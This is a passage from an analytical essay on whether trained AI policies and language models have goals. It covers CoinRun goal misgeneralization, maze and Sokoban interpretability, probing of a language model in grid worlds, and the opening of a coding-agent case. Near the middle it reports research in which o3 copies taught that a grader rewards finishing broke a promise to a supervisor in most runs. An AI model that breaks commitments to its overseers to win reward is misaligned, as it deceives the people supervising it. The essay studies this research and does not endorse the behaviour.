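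The causal test's result also depends on how one describes the system. When a policy learns from a critic, the test can find two agents, because the policy adapts to the critic's output and the critic adapts to the rewards. Kenton and colleagues also show the pair as a single agent in a coarser diagram. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic objection. The test separates ordinary variables from "mechanisms", which determine how the ordinary variables depend on one another, but it doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same model with or without separate mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only in the version that has them.

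Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, reaches a similar view by asking who owns the mechanism behind an action. He discusses a simple program that must block an attacker by stepping left or right. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow. At first the program steps at random, but successful blocks earn a reward, and it gradually learns what the arrows mean. Räz denies that its first steps are actions, because the designers and chance are responsible for everything about them. He counts the later steps as rudimentary actions, because the program acquired its tendencies through its own interactions with the attacker. A program hard-wired to follow the arrows would block every attack from the start, but Räz does not count it as an agent, because the mechanism belongs to its designers.

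He then considers what happens if the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. Versions of the program that gradually forget what they have learned recover faster, but they do worse while the arrows' meaning stays the same. The hard-wired program would never recover.

Räz objects that the hard-wired program did not acquire its mechanism and has no prospect of ever acquiring one. Only the second objection applies to the frozen network. If ownership depends on how a system got its mechanism, the frozen network owns its mechanism because it acquired it by learning. If ownership also requires the ability to go on learning, the network lost it when the engineers froze it. The first reading fits better with Räz's main idea, that control comes from a process of learning, and it brings his view close to Butlin's. The imitator would not own its mechanism on either reading, because it never learned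 from the effects of its own moves.

### Learning with fixed weights

A frozen DQN cannot learn, because it receives only the last few frames of the game and cannot use what happened a minute ago. But some policies can learn without any change to their weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers systems that solve new tasks by taking in a record of their earlier observations and actions. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) explains why this can count as reinforcement learning. A learning algorithm maps a history of interaction to the next action, and a language model with fixed weights can do the same if the history is in its context, the text it receives as input. The optimizer would then have produced a policy that contains its own learning algorithm.

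Language models can improve in this way. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small model 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a simulated laboratory, and scored it on each task before it had any experience of that task. With no memory of earlier tasks, it succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. When a program put records of its past attempts into the context, the success rate rose to 49.4 per cent with the weights unchanged. Updating the weights as well raised it only to 51.6 per cent.

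This is learning across tasks, but it doesn't show that the model learned from the consequences of its attempts. The model might have picked up useful facts about the environment, as one might from somebody else's notes. It looked fewer things up when it had the records, but it also often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand. The surrounding program also contributed by using the outcomes to decide which attempts to keep.

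Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether rewards matter by showing models their earlier attempts and changing the reward listed with each. On two sets of programming problems and a set of simulated science tasks, the model they tested improved about as much with random rewards, or none, as with true ones. Reversing the rewards, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, reduced the improvement only a little.

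They also ran a more controlled comparison on programming problems, in which six models saw the same attempts and only the rewards differed. Of 360 pairings of a model with a problem, 147 improved on having no memory, but only 14 of these improved more with true rewards than with either random or reversed ones. The models seemed mostly to imitate the attempts they saw. When one model saw earlier attempts without their rewards, the share of its answers that matched one of those attempts rose from 16.3 to 34.3 per cent. Matches increased more for the attempts with the lowest rewards than for those with the highest.

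Reversing the rewards comes close to the causal test, since a system that pursues reward should change its behaviour when different behaviour earns it. Most of these models did not. They could read the programming problems and judge the attempts for themselves, so they might reasonably have ignored a score of zero for a correct program. But this does not explain why shuffled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, so stronger ones may make better use of rewards.

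A model's training may also matter. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs do not affect its later inputs during training. Many language models now also receive reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where each step affects what comes next, so they seem to meet his two conditions. But *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) reports that models with this training often still adapt poorly by trial and error, and proposes a form of training meant to make them explore. If agency requires learning within an episode, then fewer of these models are agents than Butlin's conditions imply. A fairer test than false rewards would be to change what one of the model's commands does, without telling it, and see whether it uses the command differently after a few tries.

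## The CoinRun and maze agents: what a trained policy aims at

Even if a frozen policy acts, we still have to find out what it is trying to do. Experiments with simple games since 2021 have shown that a policy does not always pursue whatever earned it reward in training. These results revive the two objections that philosophers once raised about feedback machines.

### The coin and the wall

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for testing how well a policy performs on levels it was not trained on. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

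In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 such levels. The coin was always beside the wall at the end of the level, so the network could earn its 10 points by heading for the coin, heading for the wall or moving right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The character still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

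They call this goal misgeneralization. In new circumstances, a policy keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. If the character had got stuck or died, they would have called that a capability failure.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their network collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that only moved right, with some random jumps. They suggest that the network's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the character jumped against the end wall for ever while the coin was visible behind it.

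In Langosco and colleagues' own experiment, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced where the agent went.

### Scoring two candidate goals

In an invented example, a policy reaches both the wall and the coin in 95 of 100 training levels. Researchers then move the coin in another 100 levels and change the rules so that collecting it does not end the level. The policy reaches the wall in 95 of these levels and the coin in 30.

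On the training levels, Shepherd's measure gives 0.95 for both candidate plans, reaching the wall and getting the coin. On the new levels, it gives 0.95 for the wall but only 0.30 for the coin. These scores do not show which plan the policy has, since a clumsy coin-seeker might also score 0.30. The policy's misses are more informative, because in at least 65 levels it reached the wall without the coin, whereas a clumsy coin-seeker would more often have died on the way to the coin or turned back to try again.

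The 30 successes also need to be compared with the results of a policy that cannot see the coin. If that policy would have bumped into the coin in 28 levels, most of the 30 successes were probably accidents, like Frankie's home run. Shepherd would then credit the trained policy with less than 0.30, because his measure requires the plan to play a causal role in every level.

The average reward in training might barely have shown the difference. Suppose that 2 per cent of the training levels had a moved coin and that the policy behaved in them as it did in the test. It would have collected the coin at a rate of 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.937, against 0.95 for a policy that found the coin equally well everywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still be approximately optimal by the usual standard of average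 reward if situations that distinguish that goal from the right one are rare enough. The paper proposes training that minimises the largest expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In the invented example, the shortfall on levels with a moved coin is 0.65 however rare they are, so this kind of training would still take it into account.

A little variety in where coins appear during training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found far less misgeneralization when 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

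### What training rewarded

One could determine the policy's goal by looking at what training rewarded. Every coin in CoinRun lay beside a wall, but the agent was rewarded for touching the coin, so the reward history favours the coin over the wall as the goal.

The history of what the network learned may suggest that it aims to move right rather than to reach the coin. Moving right led to reward, so the optimizer strengthened the tendency to move right, whichever features of the screen prompted it. Dretske ties a system's purposes to the features it learned to respond to, and these may never have included the coin. Anyone who appeals to history therefore has to specify whether they mean what caused the reward or the connections that the reward strengthened.

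Butlin's idea that a history of learning sets standards of success best fits the view that the policy aims at the cause of the reward. Butlin's idea explains why running past the coin counts as a failure, which the term "goal misgeneralization" presupposes. But it does not help predict where the character will go.

The gap between reward and behaviour is plainer in another game that Langosco and colleagues tested. The character had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, the character went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The policy pursued keys, which had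 only been a means to reward, even when collecting more of them no longer helped it earn reward.

The latest reward need not be the main influence on what a policy pursues, either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to find an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again on a different object. After the second stage, the networks still tended to favour features of the first object, even when those features no longer earned a reward.

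### What the policy would do elsewhere

A counterfactual test examines how the policy behaves in a wide range of circumstances. In training, the CoinRun policy showed the varied routes and correction for disturbances that Tugby describes, but this behaviour was consistent with either the coin or the wall as the goal, so the goal-indeterminacy objection applied in full.

Moving the coin removes much of the indeterminacy about what the policy aims at. It also shows how to answer the goal-failure objection with the counterfactual test. Suppose researchers delete the coin and the character still runs to the end. This would be a failed search, like that of the man who feels around for matches that are not there, only if the policy would head for a coin wherever it was placed. It generally does not, so the run is not a failed search for the coin.

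The policy could still have been aiming at the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore describes the policy better than "reach the wall" does.

A direction is an odd sort of goal because the character can never reach it, and it does not fit the 1943 definition of purpose, which requires a final condition. Still, the trained policy dodges monsters and gets through a great variety of levels, and the hypothesis that it is trying to get further right predicts this better than the hypothesis that it has only a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way. Armstrong and colleagues' simple program, which surely has no more than such a habit, collected coins almost as well, which is some evidence that the policy has no goal either.

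Langosco and colleagues make this kind of comparison precise. They ask whether a path is more probable on the assumption that something is pursuing one of a range of goals, or on the assumption that it is a "device", which follows some arbitrary rule. If the first is more probable, one can go on to rank the goals:

probability of goal given path ∝ probability of path given goal × prior probability of goal

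If the "coin" and "wall" hypotheses start out equally likely and predict the same path in every training level, the odds stay at one to one no matter how many of those levels one watches. In another example with invented numbers, a coin-seeker would run past a moved coin in 10 per cent of levels and a wall-seeker in 70 per cent. One missed coin would then change the odds to seven to one in favour of the wall, and a second would change them to 49 to one. Neither miss would help to decide between "wall" and "right", which still predict the same path.

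They tried the method on a simple grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. But they constructed these paths by hand, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their definition also does not specify how low the reward must be to count as misgeneralization. In the invented example, 30 coins is low compared with 95 but not with 28.

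The goals that such tests uncover can be orderly. Brown and Young placed pairs of objects in mazes and recorded which one each network reached first. For each network, they scored every object using the results from some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the network's choices in the rest. The predictions matched the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of cases, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences between objects. This is good evidence that the networks were not behaving erratically, but weaker evidence of agency, because a torpedo that always turns towards the louder of two noises also has consistent preferences.

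Consistent preferences may also be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests it had learned to seek the colour. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. In both experiments, the training reward fitted either feature, so something else must have determined which one the agents learned to seek, perhaps the design of the network or how the objects looked.

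### A mouse with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later ran to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from the same project that behaved less uniformly. During its training, the cheese had been anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

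The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner diverged at some square. Always predicting "cheese" would therefore have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Using three distances to make the prediction raised the accuracy to 82.4 per cent: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the square where the routes diverged to the cheese, and the number of steps between that square and the cheese.

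Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance helped predict whether the mouse went for the cheese or the corner, even after they controlled for the number of steps, with the mouse more drawn to cheese that was closer on the screen. They conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. One could instead say that it has a single goal, which weighs reaching the cheese against reaching the corner. Both descriptions fit the same choices, so the goal-indeterminacy objection applies to how many goals the network has as well as to which ones.

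The team also examined 128 grids of numbers, called channels, that the network produces about halfway through its calculations. Each channel forms a rough map of the maze, and in 11 of them the high values tracked the cheese's position. To find out whether the network used these 11 channels, the team replaced their contents with values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move where the routes split in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

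They could also redirect the mouse by raising one number out of 32,768. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner, and editing all 11 channels was only slightly more effective than editing one. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

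This is the kind of evidence that was missing for the racing drone. The researchers altered an internal state without changing the maze, and the behaviour changed to match. But the channels seem to represent where the cheese is, and Shepherd requires a plan-state to represent something as to be done. When Mini and colleagues copied in values from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored the indicated place, just as it often ignored distant cheese. So the channels supply the cheese's location to the rest of the network, which determines whether the mouse goes there.

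A representation of the corner was harder to find in the network. The team computed how the network's activity changed when they extended the maze further towards the top right. Adding this difference to its activity in other mazes made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Perhaps no single state represents the corner. Since the corner never moves, a general tendency to go up and right, spread across the weights, would work just as well. The CoinRun policy's tendency to move right may be similar. If a policy must represent its goals, the mouse may have only one, the cheese, although its behaviour is also directed at the corner.

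### A plan inside a puzzle-solving network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to a full plan in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle game, a character pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned the game without being given a model of it. From its internal activity, the researchers could read the directions in which it would later push the boxes. They saw routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and saw the network replace a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one.

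Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design stores its routes. Some channels are active at a square if a box will later move from it in a particular direction. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, whereas doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Group size does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share by 41.3 per cent. When the team edited the channels for box movements, the network made the move the edit was meant to produce, instead of the one it would otherwise have made, in 86.3 per cent of cases.

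These routes are good candidates for plan-states. They are series of moves that end at target squares, so they supply the behaviour, order and goal that Brand's model requires. Changing them changes what the network does, so they affect its behaviour as well as predict it. It is less certain that the target squares function as the goal. One could test this directly by writing a false target into the channels that mark targets and seeing whether a route formed backward from it.

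*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a general objection to looking for goals inside networks. The paper reports training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal.

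The result is a reason not to expect a universal goal-detector. It is less damaging to the maze and Sokoban studies, which examined activity in particular networks and tested its effects there. Two people can both remember the same phone number even if they store it in different brain cells. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar channels in four more separately trained networks.

### Whether a policy can aim at reward

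The remaining candidate is reward. Perhaps the CoinRun policy was aiming at the 10 points, rather than the coin or the wall, and was wrong about how to get them. It would then resemble the driver who chases Jones because he mistakes him for Smith, and its running past the coin would not be evidence that it wasn't aiming at reward.

Alex Turner argues that a trained policy does not, in general, try to optimise reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a network moves right when its input shows open ground ahead and then earns 10 points, training makes it more likely to move right when the input shows open ground. This does not require the network to represent the points or want them.

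Training selects policies that get high reward, but that is not enough reason to expect them to seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanied reward, such as reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

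Their experiment with the permeable wall is also evidence against the view that the policy is a mistaken reward-seeker. The critic from the policy's training gave its highest estimate of future reward just before the character passed through the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on that estimate. If the policy had been pursuing reward as the critic estimated it, it should have stopped at the wall or come back, but it kept going. The policy could in principle contain some other estimate of reward, but the experiment gives no evidence of one.

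Turner's argument was originally about model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, like the one that trained the CoinRun network. *when is reward ever the optimization target* discusses a reply by the online writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. That is true of some systems, such as R-Max, which chooses its moves by their expected reward. One can therefore accept Turner's account of CoinRun and still hold that some trained systems aim at reward.

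Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They can already reason about what will score well, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he first thought, though he still doubts it will become a language model's main aim.

Ordinary training can't distinguish a model that seeks high scores from one that does what its developers intend, just as it couldn't distinguish aiming for the coin from aiming for the wall. The two models behave alike as long as the grader, the automated process that scores them, rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used copies of OpenAI's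 o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Some copies learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others learned the reverse.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

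A further experiment on coding style makes it less likely that the late version had simply absorbed the documents better. During training, the models sided more and more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, but their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. On some kinds of task, the increase in siding with the grader was small or uncertain.

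This is much stronger evidence of aiming at reward than anything in CoinRun, because changing the model's belief about what earns reward changed what it did. But the experiment does not show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both.

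## A language model finding its way through a grid world

Unlike the CoinRun policy, which had to learn a goal from reward, a language model can be given its goal in a sentence and attempt a maze without any training on mazes. Even when the goal is stated, one has to check whether it steers the model, because a model can process an instruction without acting on it.

### The task

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a map made of rows of symbols, with A for its position, G for the goal and # for walls. It was told to reach G in as few steps as possible. It reasoned in text and then answered with one move: up, down, left or right. A program carried out the move and supplied the new map.

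The team gave the model the whole map. When they instead hid the areas the model had not yet come near, it backtracked needlessly and headed into known dead ends, as did the much stronger GPT-5.1. These failures might reflect poor exploration rather than the lack of a goal, so the team stopped using hidden maps. Newer models may cope better, since *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) reports that GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash improved considerably in mazes they had to explore once they could keep written notes.

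Arghal and colleagues varied grid size from 7×7 to 15×15 and wall density from zero to that of a maze without loops. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. All of its moves on open grids were optimal, meaning that they lay on a shortest route, but only 66.6 per cent were optimal in the densest mazes. The share of optimal moves also fell with grid size, from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest.

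The team tested changes that should not have affected the results, because they preserve the length of the shortest route and the number of walls. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that favoured moving right, as the CoinRun policy did, could produce the same result. If the starts and goals were scattered evenly, reflecting the grids would help it on some as much as it hurt on others, leaving its average unchanged. Such a bias is plausible, because *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the model leaned towards "right" when it had to answer before reasoning.

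### Useful and useless keys

The team also built grids that contained a key. In one kind, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. In another, there was no door, so the key was useless. A third kind had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the team compared it with otherwise identical grids without the key.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
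|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model clearly handled the subgoal, since 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal when the door was in place. But the key also attracted it on the grids without a door, where the key was useless. On those grids, 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. The lower success rate on the two-route grids with a key is weaker evidence of this attraction, because a gap of four points in about 100 attempts could easily be chance.

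Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they included a long explanation of how keys open doors, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key first. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar symbol, or cutting that explanation, would help separate the two influences.

Either way, it would be odd to say that the model had a goal of collecting keys, since it left the useless key alone in 83 per cent of attempts on the grids without a door. The key seems more like a distraction that sometimes drew the model away from its task, like the bright yellow flower that tempts Buehler's birder while she looks for a robin.

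### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model converts each token, or small piece of text, into a long list of numbers, which each layer recalculates. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to work out a fact from these numbers. They give it many examples with the right answers, then test it on new ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a well-known case in which researchers used probes on a model trained on the board game Othello. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

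Arghal and colleagues recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activity at three tokens just before it began to reason and three just before it answered. They used probes to predict what a square contained from this activity and the square's coordinates. A small neural network probe was right about 70 per cent of the time overall and 75.7 per cent of the time on 11×11 grids. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, was right 39.1 per cent of the time on the same grids. The information was therefore not in a simple form, and the neural network may have computed some of it rather than just reading it from the model's activity.

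The decoded maps were blurred. The probe tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal or as the model's own position. When the team took only the most likely square for each, that square was on average less than two steps from the right one, even on the largest grids. Walls were harder to recover. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent by the end of the model's reasoning.

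Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time from the model's activity before reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time from the activity after reasoning. It predicted longer sequences better from the activity before reasoning, where it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the map and the longer route and towards the next move.

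They compare the 7.3 per cent with random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1 per cent of the time. But routes through a grid contain long straight stretches. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model repeated its previous move 70 per cent of the time. Someone who picked a direction at random and predicted it for all five moves would then be right in 0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 6 per cent of cases. A probe that detected roughly where the goal was could do better still without finding any plan.

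The team also compared the model's moves with the maps they had decoded, and found that on average 82.5 per cent of the moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded one. The team takes this as a sign that many mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

This is a good question, since a driver who follows a wrong map is still heading for her destination, but the answer is less secure. There are only four moves, so a mistake will often fit an inaccurate map by chance. On the 7×7 grids, 86.6 per cent of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, so those errors were probably the probe's rather than the model's. In nearly every condition, the real grid accounted for the model's moves better than the decoded map did, as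 one would expect if the model draws on the typed map throughout its reasoning and does not depend on the activity that the probe examined. The decoded map matched the moves better when the team allowed up to ten candidate squares for the goal and the model's position, but with so many candidates most moves will be right for one of them.

### Does the model have a plan-state?

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion, on which a system represents information only if it uses that information to perform the task. Shepherd's plan-states must also specify what to do. The decoded maps at most describe how things are, so the decoded moves are the better candidates for plan-states.

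Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that predicting a model's future outputs is not enough to show planning, because a probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which need not plan. They require an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to produce that word and to prepare for it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". In several Qwen-3 models, they found activity that represented the coming word. Switching it off made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying it made "an" more likely in cases where the model had previously got the article wrong.

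A similar test for the grid would replace the activity that represents one route with activity that represents another, leave the map unchanged, and check whether the model's move matched the new route. The effect would have to appear in the next move, because the model starts from a new map each time and keeps no record of its earlier reasoning.

Nobody seems to have done this successfully with GPT-OSS-20B. Arghal and colleagues tried a simpler edit, called activation patching, on 7×7 grids. They took activity from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different and copied it into the original run. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always changed it, but only at the map's own symbols or at the token just before the answer. Since this comes close to giving the model the other map in the first case and the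 other answer in the second, neither result shows that the model forms a plan between reading the map and answering.

Okcu and colleagues edited the model's activity at the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern did. Replacing all of one layer's activity at those tokens produced the intended move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

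A failed edit is weak evidence that a network has no plan, because the researchers may have edited the wrong thing. Earlier attempts to steer small maze-solving networks with linear probes had failed. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) separated the activity of two such networks into finer components. By switching on the component for a passage between two squares, they could make a network behave as though it were in a different maze. One of the networks stored each passage in two components, which may explain why the earlier edits had not worked. These components represent the maze, not future moves, but *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) cites comparable research on a chess network that encodes its best move several turns ahead and, in some positions, depends on that information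 to choose its current move.

Editing GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning works much better. Okcu and colleagues showed the model one map followed by part of the reasoning it had produced for another, then made it answer. On average, it gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 13 to 17 per cent to its original move on the map shown. The researchers also inserted a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its original move a probability below 70 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than one case in ten.

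The sentence "The correct move here is up" represents moving up as the thing to do, and it alters what the model does. The written reasoning is therefore the best candidate for a plan-state in this system, even if the plan is often only one step long. This doesn't show that the model's sentences usually decide the move. Okcu and colleagues forced the model to answer at many points in its reasoning and found that its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Much of the second half of the reasoning could have changed the move but didn't. Where the text later announced a choice, the preference had typically settled about 520 tokens earlier.

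### Measuring goals from behaviour

Other researchers try to measure goal-directedness without looking inside the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It follows Dennett in treating a goal as real to the extent that it helps predict behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with some level of skill, and is otherwise as random as possible, then compares the resulting predictions with blind guessing:

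score = average log probability under the goal hypothesis − average log probability under blind guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best hypothesis of this kind gives each move an average log probability of −0.50. Blind guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

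A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. The score therefore needs a sign, to distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it, before it can count as evidence of wanting cheese. It also depends on which outcomes one considers. Any system that behaves in a fixed way scores the maximum for the "goal" of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so we would learn very little from a language model's score with respect to its own text. And if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. A mouse that can get cheese only by pressing a lever may appear to want the lever. One can test whether it wants the lever itself by disconnecting the lever from the cheese and seeing whether the mouse still presses it, as with the useless key in the grid world.

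The old objections to feedback machines also apply here. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives a new form of the goal-failure objection, in which a mouse searches a maze with no cheese in it. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its score for cheese is zero, however hard it searches. The paper also raises the problem of distinguishing the goal of eating cheese from that of eating this cheese, or eating it now. A score from one environment cannot separate goals that predict the same behaviour there, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's behaviour in new settings, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent.

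Maximum entropy goal-directedness makes some allowance for poor skill, but a clumsy system still scores low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead ask how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. To estimate its measuring skill, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of a single block. Suppose that random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres and that a model with this skill could reach 18. If it builds a tower of 17 centimetres, it achieves 2 of the 3 centimetres of possible improvement and scores 0.67. A model with poor measuring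 skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill allows.

Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full marks on some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then took one per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall.

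A low score on this measure suggests that a model could have done better but didn't, which is closer to what people mean by not really trying. GPT-OSS-20B's detours to a useless key seem to be a small example, since a model that can fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal can presumably reach the goal without the key when it isn't needed. But the score depends on an accurate estimate of ability. If a model also makes little effort on the separate task used to measure its ability, that ability will be underestimated and the score will be too high. The score will be too low if the model can do each part of the task but doesn't see how the parts fit together.

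Everitt and colleagues assess only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and such a model might stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity very effectively. Its low score would then be evidence of a competing goal, but we could not identify that goal from the tower alone.

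## A coding agent that recovers from its errors

Unlike the model in the grid world, a coding agent has to find where the problem is, and it keeps a record of what it has tried. By late 2026, these agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but an older, much shorter run is easier to follow.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes complete records of several software repairs. The system, also called SWE-agent, consists of a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and a scaffold that gives the model commands for searching, viewing and editing files. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command.

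### One repair, step by step

The task was to fix a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint can warn programmers about comments that begin with certain tags, such as "TODO". A user had chosen the tags "YES" and "???", but Pylint reported only the comment that began with "YES". It ignored any tag that was entirely punctuation.

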